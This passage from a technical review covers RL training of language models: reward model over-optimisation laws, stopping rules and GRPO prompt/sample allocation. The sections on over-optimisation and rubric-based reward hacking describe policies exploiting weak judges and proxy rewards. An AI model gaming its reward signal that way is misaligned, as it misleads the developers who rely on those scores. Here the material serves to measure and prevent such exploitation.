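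The type of reward probably matters as well. With automatic checks, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers fail. With 16 samples, that happens 85% of the time to a policy that solves the problem 1% of the time, but only 3% of the time to a larger policy that solves it 20% of the time. More of the larger policy's compute therefore goes into useful updates. A reward model removes this disadvantage for small policies, but its errors may hold back a large one, whereas an automatic check is equally reliable at every policy size. No study has tested this explanation by training the same range of policy sizes with both kinds of reward, so a developer whose tasks include both should measure the effect of size separately for each.

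## Sizing the reward model and deciding when to stop optimising against it

An automatic check gives a correct answer the same score throughout training, but a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which optimisation amplifies the reward model's errors.

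Using more compute to train the policy can't remove this limit. More prompts, samples or training steps move the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, but they don't improve how well the reward model captures people's preferences. That depends on the reward model's size and training data. A developer using a learned reward therefore has to decide how large to make the reward model, how much data to train it on, and when to stop optimising the policy against it.

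### Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated judge

Tracking over-optimisation closely with human judgments would be too expensive for most projects. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model. It picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

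The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. In the RL formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and then found that it still fitted the data up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The RL formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0, but the alternatives with a finite slope fitted or extrapolated worse.

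The peak of the RL curve is where its derivative is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

The gold reward falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. The table gives illustrative values for α = 1:

| β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
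|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the best possible reward by about a third and moves the peak to almost three times the KL divergence, so a better reward model also makes a longer run worthwhile. Lowering β again to 0.3 adds three times as much reward as the first reduction, so a forecast of the peak is very sensitive to errors in β.

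### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among answers with a score of s, the average true quality is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

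If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the quality, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality. With this kind of noise, quality rises less than the score does, but more optimisation still helps.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer. They interpret the fitted α as reflecting the loss from noise and the fitted β as reflecting failures on unfamiliar answers, but they didn't measure the two causes separately.

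### Reward model size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

When the team varied the proxy's size, a single α fitted all the RL runs, and β fell smoothly, by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameter count. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly. A developer could therefore estimate β from a few small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one. But the trend can't continue indefinitely, because β would eventually reach zero and over-optimisation would disappear.

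More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but α and β didn't change with data size according to any simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the data barely helped. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass and 0.693 for guessing, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The threshold may be specific to this set-up, since in some of the team's other internal results larger reward models needed less data to start improving.

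To test the effect of policy size, the team compared policies with 1.2B and 6B parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, which agrees with the shrinking gains that Hou and colleagues later saw under learned rewards. It didn't over-optimise more. Both policies reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about policies hundreds of times larger.

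Adding a KL penalty to PPO let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect as stopping early. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, the team left it at zero in their other runs. They warn that the result could depend heavily on the training settings.

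### Scaling the reward model in newer work

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed the missing formula for data. In their model, the best achievable gain is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. Part of the argument is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) better than average. No amount of optimisation can gain more than that. The other part is the limit of σ√(2K) for a given divergence, which holds however good the reward model is.

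The two limits balance when the KL budget K is about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Each tenfold increase in comparisons therefore justifies raising K by about 2.3. K itself is harder to set because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, K would be 12.6 if every answer were relevant and 5.7 if one in a thousand were.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data term by training proxies of 0.6B to 4B on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70B gold model. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gain, and about 95–96% when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. They selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy, so their budget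 rule is untested for PPO, which Gao and colleagues found needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The theory also predicts a plateau rather than a fall, because it assumes that the reward model uses its data optimally.

Adding preference comparisons helps only if they are good. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets combined did worse than one trained on a curated mixture. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward model validation loss fell as a power law in training compute, with an R² of 0.99. A lower validation loss doesn't guarantee a better policy. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal validation loss would resist over-optimisation equally well, but found only weak evidence for this.

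Raychev and colleagues measured how the judge's size affected the policy itself in story-writing experiments. They trained a 4B policy with judges of different sizes and averaged the Elo scores of each run's five best checkpoints. With judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, the average was 1,467 for a 4B judge, 1,513 for an 8B judge and 1,630 for a 14B judge, so it kept rising even when the judge was larger than the policy. With judges that reasoned first, the average was slightly higher for the 8B judge than for the 14B judge, at 1,488 and 1,437.

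A formula fitted to all 16 of their configurations gives about 136 Elo points for each doubling in the size of a direct judge and 176 for each doubling in the size of the policy. Enlarging the judge adds much less compute than enlarging the policy, so it probably gains more Elo per unit of compute, in line with Hou and colleagues' comparison of 9B and 32B reward models. The formula hasn't been tested on new runs.

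Training a judge for longer doesn't always produce a better policy. One 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but training against the 250-step version produced the better policy.

### Over-optimisation in newer systems

The RL formula also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward and finds that the formula has half the error of a quadratic fit in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

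A common remedy is to collect new preferences on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, with the same α and β every time, the total reward is

$$R = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The best total distance and the best total reward then grow in proportion to k, so ten rounds would give ten times the gain of one round.

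Actual gains stop much sooner. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410M policy, reward models of 70M and 160M, and a 7B gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After further rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

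Reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same amount of data from the SFT baseline. Training on all the rounds' comparisons did better still. Restarting the policy from the SFT baseline in each round worked best. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, and the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. This contradicts the assumption that gains add up from round to round.

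Current systems often use a language model as the judge, which scores each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. On medical questions, the weak judge's verdicts matched the panel's on 83% of criteria, and the strong judge's matched on 92%.

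Every 25 steps, the team examined the criteria that the judge had just started crediting. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies of 14B and 32B exploited the weak judge in the same way.

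These results agree with the main 2022 finding that a better reward model delays the peak. They don't confirm the formula, because the team plotted scores against training steps rather than KL divergence.

### Stopping in time

The RL formula gives a simple estimate of what a badly timed stop loses. At x times the peak distance, the policy keeps a share x(1 − log x) of its best gain, whatever the values of α and β:

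| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.4 | 2 | 92% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the first column also gives the approximate relative number of steps. Stopping at half the ideal number loses about 15% of the gain, and training for twice the ideal number loses 39%. Stopping early is therefore safer when the location of the peak is uncertain.

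Fresh human comparisons between checkpoints are the most trustworthy signal for when to stop. People can't easily locate the peak this way, because checkpoints near it differ so little. For a gain the size of InstructGPT's, 176 Elo points, an 8% loss is 14 points. The better checkpoint would then win 52% of comparisons, and distinguishing that from an even split takes about 2,400 comparisons. A 39% loss corresponds to a win rate of about 60%, which about 100 comparisons can detect. A modest panel at a few checkpoints can therefore catch a serious decline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends held-out human judgments for the final system, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

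Between human checks, developers can use a second reward model that plays no part in training, as Bai and colleagues did. A judge from another model family is less likely to share the training judge's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check of this kind every 20 steps, with a judge that costs 20 times as much as the training judge. At 1,000 rollouts per step, checking 100 answers each time would add 10% to the cost of scoring. If the second judge's scores fall while the training scores rise, that is a sign of over-optimisation. A judge that was merely stricter would give lower scores, but they would still rise with the training scores.

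*EvalStop* (2026) bases a stopping rule on such a curve. The rule ends the run after k consecutive declines in a separate evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. The choice of k matters because the scores are noisy. If the true score is flat and the errors are independent, any four consecutive evaluations have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three declines in a row, so a false stop is quite likely in a run with 25 evaluations. A false stop does little harm when the true score is flat, but during a slow climb it would miss further gains.

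Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge during evaluation. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy learned to meet the criteria unprompted, and stopped shrinking when quality stopped improving. Its best point was within 100 steps of the panel's in all four runs, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. An error of 100 steps is still large for a policy that peaks at step 200.

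A KL budget takes the least effort to monitor but is hard to choose. Budgets don't transfer between best-of-n and RL, and they may not transfer between model sizes either, even though Gao and colleagues' two policy sizes peaked at the same divergence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method without a reference model and found that a 2.8B policy over-optimised severely at divergences similar to those that 1B and 6.9B policies reached without immediate collapse. A budget can also be too tight. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the setting that keeps the policy close to its reference, the peak Elo score under their reference judge rose from 357 to 1,122. The best way to set a budget is to run a pilot with the same algorithm, reward model and, if possible, policy size until an independent judge's score falls.

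*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that ends a trial run when the divergence rises too quickly for several steps in a row, because the policy is then changing too fast to learn stably. It detects instability, but a slow, steady rise can still end in over-optimisation, so the rule can't replace an independent judge. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of over-optimisation gave a 7B policy a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a KL penalty.

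### How well a gold model stands in for people

Human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, researchers imitate this in experiments by choosing a gold model much larger than the proxy, so that the proxy can't capture it fully either. But the gold model is still a neural network, often of the same family as the proxy and trained on similar text. The two may share blind spots that people don't have, in which case the experiments would understate over-optimisation.

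One prompt in Gao and colleagues' data is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 selection with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55. Most people would call that over-optimisation, even though the gold score rose. Gao and colleagues also point out that people's labels may not match what they really want, which their set-up can't capture.

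Raychev and colleagues found similar problems. Their 32B reference judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out story pairs. It gave high scores to a policy that opened 94% of its stories with the same line, a defect that readers of several stories would notice. The team then had a different model compare the best stories from policies trained with direct judges against those from policies trained with reasoning judges. It preferred the direct-judge stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm the reference judge's clear preference for them.

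Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of frontier models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with one another, but only on whether an answer met a given criterion. Even with the strong judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A gold model that applies the same rubric as the training judge can't detect this kind of failure.

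The trends in these results are more reliable than the numbers. Studies with gold models from 6B to 70B agree that more preference data raises the best achievable quality, and several found the same for larger reward models. The values of α and β, and the divergence at the peak, are specific to one pair of proxy and gold models. A developer training a model for human users has to estimate them again from human comparisons.

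## Dividing a fixed budget between more prompts and more samples per prompt

A developer has to divide the sampling budget, C = B_p × n × M, between prompts per batch (B_p), samples per prompt (n) and training steps (M). GRPO can't learn from a single answer per prompt, and in the largest experiment on this question the best n reached the hundreds at large budgets, even though simple statistics favour many prompts with one answer each.

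### Why more prompts give a less noisy update

Each training step estimates the policy gradient from a limited batch, so the estimate is noisy. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, split its variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{V_b}{B_p} + \frac{V_w}{B_p\,n}$$

V_b, the variance between prompts, measures how much the average gradient differs from one prompt to another. V_w, the variance within prompts, measures how much the gradient differs between rollouts on the same prompt. Averaging n rollouts on one prompt leaves a variance of V_b + V_w/n, and averaging over B_p independent prompts divides that by B_p. Extra rollouts per prompt therefore reduce only the V_w term, while extra prompts reduce both.

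For a fixed number of rollouts per step, R = B_p × n, the variance is (V_w + nV_b)/R, where V_w is the variance within prompts and V_b is the variance between prompts. It is smallest at n = 1. If V_b were a tenth of V_w, going from 1 sample per prompt to 8 would raise the variance by 64%, and going from 8 to 64 would roughly quadruple it.

Choi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 rollouts per step to compare one answer to each of 64 prompts with eight answers to each of 8 prompts. Both setups used the same precomputed baselines. An approximate measure of gradient variance was higher with eight answers per prompt at all 20 steps. The gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics.

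Full training runs on six domains also supported this. With two samples per prompt, where each answer's baseline was the other answer's score, a 4B policy averaged 56.4 on 17 benchmarks. With eight samples and DAPO, the GRPO variant, it averaged 56.8. A 7B policy averaged 48.3 and 48.0 in the same two setups. The compute budgets were equal, so a much cruder baseline did little harm when the batch held more prompts. Replacing that baseline with a prediction from a small linear model that reads the policy's internal activations raised the averages to 58.1 and 49.9, still with two samples per prompt.

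### Why GRPO needs several samples

The variance formula assumes that the baseline for each prompt is already known, but GRPO has to estimate it from the prompt's own samples. If each answer's baseline is the average score of the other n − 1 answers, the variance of the advantage is n/(n − 1) times what it would be with a perfectly known baseline. The increase is 100% at n = 2, 33% at n = 4, 7% at n = 16 and under 2% at n = 64. GRPO also includes the answer itself in the average, but this only shrinks all the advantages by the same factor. Improving the baseline is therefore a good reason to go from 2 samples per prompt to 8 or 16, but not to go much further.

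The other reason for sampling in groups is that a group with equal scores teaches the policy nothing. With a pass rate of p, a group has both correct and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to a batch of 1,024 rollouts when the policy solves every prompt 5% of the time:

| Samples per prompt | Prompts in the batch | Chance of a mixed group | Mixed groups | Correct answers per mixed group | Rollouts in uniform groups |
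|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 19% | 47 | 1.1 | 81% |
| 16 | 64 | 56% | 36 | 1.4 | 44% |
| 64 | 16 | 96% | 15 | 3.3 | 4% |

Larger groups waste fewer rollouts, but the batch covers fewer prompts and so contains fewer informative (mixed) groups. By this count alone, small groups are always better. At a pass rate of 0.5% the difference is small, with 5.1, 4.9 and 4.4 mixed groups from the smallest group size to the largest. At 50% it is much larger.

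The number of informative groups is a poor guide on its own because the groups aren't equally useful. The batch contains about 51 correct answers whatever the group size. With 4 samples per prompt, they are spread over 47 prompts, and each is compared with at most three wrong answers. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives a single correct answer an advantage of +1.7 in a group of 4 and +7.9 in a group of 64.

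The count also covers only one step. Over a whole run on a fixed set of prompts, each prompt receives the same number of rollouts on average, whether it gets 64 in one visit or 4 in each of sixteen visits. With smaller groups, the policy can change between visits, which may help or hurt.

Uniform groups, in which every sample succeeds or every sample fails, seem to hurt performance when n is small. *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a 3B model to answer questions with a search engine, reports a drop of 0.9 points when the group size falls from 5 to 3 and attributes it to uniform groups. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes a way to learn from uniform groups when training robot-control models. With 512 rollouts per update, the method helped most at 8 samples per group, less at 16 and hardly at all at 32, probably because few groups of 32 were uniform.

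### The largest test of how to divide the budget

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide budgets of different sizes between prompts and samples per prompt. Most runs used GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with further runs on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts were math problems, and the rewards were 1 or 0.

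The team sorted the problems by the starting policy's pass rate over 16 attempts. The easy set had 6,000 problems with pass rates of 30–60%, and the hard set had 5,000 with pass rates of at most 6.25%, or one success in 16. Each set had 300 validation problems of the same difficulty. The runs used 32 to 1,024 prompts per batch and 8 to 2,048 samples per prompt, capped at 65,536 rollouts per step on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set.

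For each n, the team fitted a rising S-shaped curve to the validation pass rate as a function of the number of rollouts. The compute-optimal n at a given budget, written n*(C), is the n whose curve is highest at that budget.

### How the best number of samples changes with the budget

With 32 prompts per batch, runs with few samples per prompt improved fastest at first but levelled off early, while runs with more samples started slowly and kept improving for longer. The best number of samples per prompt for a given compute budget, n*(C), therefore rose with the budget on both sets. On a log-log plot, n*(C) rose almost in a straight line and then flattened. On the easy set it levelled off at 512, and runs with up to 2,048 samples never did better.

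It is safer to describe the optimum as several hundred than as exactly 512. The tested values were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the true optimum could be some distance to either side. Validation scores based on four answers to each of 300 problems also have a sampling error of up to about 1.4 points, which is larger than the 0.5-point steps the team used to identify improvements.

Cheng and colleagues expected n*(C) to flatten, because the policy can learn only so much from its training problems, however precise each update is. They tested this by cutting the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500. n*(C) then levelled off at 256 samples per problem, and with 512 the policy overfitted and its validation score fell.

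The best number of samples per prompt also seemed lower with more prompts per batch, for example 16 at 1,024 prompts. The team suspects the cap on rollouts per step caused this. On the hard set, the cap allows at most 16 samples per prompt at that batch size, so the result gives no evidence about larger numbers.

On hard problems, the optimal number of samples per prompt levelled off sooner, and 512 samples gave a lower final score. This is surprising, since problems that are rarely solved seem to need more attempts. The team explains that many hard problems give no signal even with hundreds of samples. Using fewer samples per prompt and more training steps lets the policy improve on problems it already solves occasionally.

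### Reliability and coverage

Extra samples improved different metrics on the two sets. Cheng and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean a rise in worst@4, which requires all four attempts to be correct, and "coverage" to mean a rise in best@4, which requires only one correct attempt.

On the easy set, worst@4 peaked at a larger n than best@4. A few samples are enough to find one correct answer to an easy problem, and larger groups mainly made the policy more reliable. On the hard set, larger groups helped the policy solve more problems at least once, and worst@4 peaked at a smaller n than best@4.

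The conflict was sharpest on problems that the starting policy had failed in all 128 attempts. On these, more samples per prompt raised best@4, but worst@4 peaked at 64 samples and could be lower at 256. A developer whose users will check several answers can therefore justify more samples on very hard problems than one whose users will see a single answer.

### Trading samples against prompts

The first comparison fixed the number of prompts, so a run with 512 samples per prompt also had 64 times as many rollouts per step as a run with 8. Part of the benefit could come from the larger batch, a problem that also affected Hou and colleagues' 2024 experiment. Two other results help separate the effect of batch size from that of samples per prompt.

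On easy problems, enlarging the batch with more samples per prompt changed the validation score by 9.2%, while enlarging it with more prompts changed it by only 1.9%. The two effects should have been similar if only the total batch size mattered. On hard problems, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%, too close to show that samples per prompt matter more.

The team also fixed the batch at 8,192 rollouts on the easy set and varied the split between prompts and samples per prompt. With few training steps, many prompts with few samples each worked best. As the number of steps grew, the best number of samples per prompt rose along another S-shaped curve, and the best number of prompts fell.

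This fits the variance formula only at the start, when extra prompts expose the policy to more of the training set. After many steps, the policy has seen each of the 6,000 problems several times, so extra prompts per batch only add repetition, which can lead to overfitting. The variance formula assumes a supply of new prompts, which a long run on a small set doesn't have.

On hard problems, the best number of samples per prompt rose, fell, then rose again as the number of steps increased. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the policy first needs enough samples to get any signal, then more prompts to avoid overfitting to the few it can solve, and finally more samples again. The measurements were noisy, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

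### Trading samples against steps

For a single problem, theory favours more steps. Cheng and colleagues extended a known result for a simplified policy that picks from a list of possible answers. After t steps with n samples each, the policy's distance from the best possible score is at most about

$$\frac{a}{n\,t} + \frac{b}{t}$$

where a and b are constants and b is much smaller. In the first term, samples and steps are interchangeable, because doubling either halves it. Only more steps reduce the second term. For a fixed product of n and t, the best choice would be one sample and as many steps as possible.

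In the experiments, using more samples per prompt gave better results at high compute budgets. The team attributes the difference to interference, where an update that helps on one problem makes the policy worse on others. They compared 8 and 128 samples per prompt at the same total compute. With 8 samples, solve rates on some easy-set problems that the starting policy had solved 30–60% of the time fell to near zero, while others rose to nearly 100%. With 128 samples, the improvement was more even. On the hard set, 128 samples left fewer problems unsolved, while 8 samples produced large gains on some problems and none on many others.

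These distributions show uneven progress but don't prove that interference caused it. The batch was also larger with 128 samples per prompt, so each update was less noisy, and that alone might spread the gains more evenly.

Another experiment rules out a more accurate baseline as the reason larger groups help. With 128 prompts per batch, the team drew 256 answers per prompt to estimate the baseline but trained on a random 64 of them. The policy did about as well as one that drew only 64, and worse than one that trained on all 256. That agrees with the n/(n − 1) calculation, where the baseline adds less than 2% to the variance at n = 64. The team concludes that larger groups help through broader exploration, with the policy learning from a wider range of answers. But training on all 256 answers also quadruples the batch, which lowers the noise, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

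### Conditions for a stable run

These patterns appeared only when training was stable. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for 1,024 rollouts per step and scaled it with the square root of the batch size, which gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ for 8,192 rollouts. At that size, keeping the rate at 10⁻⁶ slowed learning, and scaling it linearly with the batch size made training unstable.

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the square-root rule on a larger model with GRPO and found that the policy learned about equally well per rollout with batches of 512 to 8,192 rollouts. When they doubled the smaller of two batches without raising the learning rate, the policy needed 67% more rollouts to reach the same score. An experiment that varies n at a constant learning rate will therefore tend to underestimate the benefit of large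 groups.

The rule stopped working at 16,384 rollouts per step, where the policy needed 60% more rollouts than at 8,192. Cheng and colleagues' run with 32 prompts and 512 samples per prompt used the same batch size. Groups of 512 use rollouts inefficiently at first and outperform smaller groups only when the budget is big enough for the smaller groups to have levelled off.

Larger batches can still save time. On fixed hardware, Li and colleagues' policy reached its target score 29% sooner with 8,192 rollouts per step than with 1,024, because GPUs generate answers more efficiently in large batches.

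Cheng and colleagues kept the KL penalty and the bonus for varied output only on easy problems, where the policy's answers could quickly become too uniform without enough of the bonus. On hard problems, the bonus could push the policy into ever longer and more random answers. Filtering out uniform groups reduced this instability but didn't eliminate it, and training without the two terms worked better. They also recommend leaving both terms out for problem sets of mixed difficulty.

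The mix of problems in the training set also mattered. When the team trained only on problems that the starting policy had never solved, the policy became much worse at easier ones. Replacing half of the set with easy problems prevented most of this loss and only slightly reduced the score on hard problems. Adding problems that the policy already solved 60–90% of the time didn't help and sometimes hurt.

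In all of these mixtures, 64 samples per prompt beat 8 at high compute, except on the easiest test problems. The other two starting models showed the same pattern, though the best number of samples differed, and their validation scores on easy problems stopped rising or fell at 128 samples. The pattern also held with PPO and CISPO, which suggests that the benefit of extra samples doesn't come from how GRPO estimates the baseline.

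### Why other studies found little effect

Several studies seem to contradict these results. Khatri and colleagues saw no clear trend between 8 and 32 samples per prompt, and Hou and colleagues found that gains mostly levelled off after 4. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), a 3B model trained to locate items on a screen averaged 63.4, 63.3 and 63.5 with 4, 8 and 32 samples. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a gain of 1.0 point from 5 samples to 8 but only 0.2 from 8 to 16.

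These studies tested narrow ranges. Cheng and colleagues tested values from 8 to 2,048, so most of their gain lies beyond the largest group in any of these studies. Going from 8 to 32 covers only a quarter of that range on a logarithmic scale.

The experiments also held different things constant. Khatri and colleagues fixed the rollouts per step, so every extra sample removed a prompt. Li and colleagues also fixed the rollouts per step when they compared 8 and 16 samples at 1,024 and 2,048 rollouts, and the learning curves nearly matched. They had removed prompts that the policy always or never solved, and favoured those with a pass rate near 50%. At that rate, a group of 8 contains both correct and incorrect answers 99% of the time, so using larger groups can do little to reduce the number with all correct or all incorrect answers.

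The benefit of larger groups is also harder to see at small budgets. The screen-locating model trained on about 5,100 examples, so one pass takes about 20,000 rollouts with 4 samples per prompt and 163,000 with 32, while Cheng and colleagues measured their budgets in millions of rollouts. Tan and colleagues likewise found that larger groups did better only at large budgets. BroRL, a 2025 project that Li and colleagues describe, also supports using large groups in long runs. It raised the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 512 and reported fewer uniform groups and broader exploration.

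Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how the experiments were designed. There is little reason to use more than 8 or 16 samples per prompt in a short run, or in one with a fixed batch size and mostly moderately difficult prompts. There is more reason to do so in a long run that passes over the same problems many times.

### An allocation procedure

The following procedure adapts Cheng and colleagues' advice, which is to tune n for the budget, use the smallest stable number of prompts per batch, and use the rest of the budget for training steps.

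1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the SFT baseline and record the pass rates. Use the KL penalty and the bonus for varied output if most rates are between about 30% and 60%, and leave both out if many are near zero.
2. Choose the score to optimise. The average pass rate suits most uses, and best@k suits users who will check several answers.
3. Find a good learning rate at a moderate batch size, such as 1,024 rollouts per step. Scale it with the square root of the batch size, and check the result above about 8,000 rollouts, where the rule may fail.
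4. Find the smallest number of prompts per batch that trains stably. Cheng and colleagues' easy set worked with 32, and hard problems needed more.
5. Run pilots at that number of prompts with 8, 32 and 128 samples, and plot validation scores against total rollouts. If two curves are level when the pilots end, prefer the one with more samples, since it will probably keep rising for longer.
6. Calculate the training steps from M = C / (B_p × n) and check that enough remain.
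7. Count the passes over the training set. If validation scores fall while training scores rise, add prompts or stop earlier before adding samples.

For example, a budget of 2,048,000 rollouts with 64 prompts per batch allows 2,000 training steps at 16 samples per prompt, 500 at 64 and 125 at 256. If the training set has 6,000 prompts, those runs make about 21, 5 and 1.3 passes over it. The run with 256 samples per prompt may have too few steps for the policy to improve much, however good each update is.

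If the hardware fixes the number of rollouts per step, using more prompts means taking fewer samples per prompt. A run with few steps should then use more prompts, and a long run on easy problems should use more samples per prompt. The procedure gives every prompt the same number of samples, but methods like the one in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) give more to prompts whose samples have mixed results.

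The procedure is best supported for policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, short single answers and rewards of 1 or 0. The case for large n is weaker with a learned reward, because the samples for a prompt rarely all get the same reward and over-optimisation can end a run before large groups start to help.

Tasks with many turns, where the policy works in a terminal or uses other tools, are a more serious exception because each rollout takes so much compute. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with 16 rollouts per task to PPO with one. On terminal tasks with 512 rollouts per update, the best PPO version scored 38.8 and GRPO scored 32.9. At 2,048 rollouts, all the versions were within 0.6 points of each other. PPO with 128 rollouts scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342.

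The terminal comparison had only one training run per setting, and PPO's critic had access to each task's hidden tests during training. It still suggests that a developer with a small budget for long tasks should consider training a critic and sampling each task only once, which also maximizes the number of different tasks in the batch.

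## Giving some prompts more samples than others

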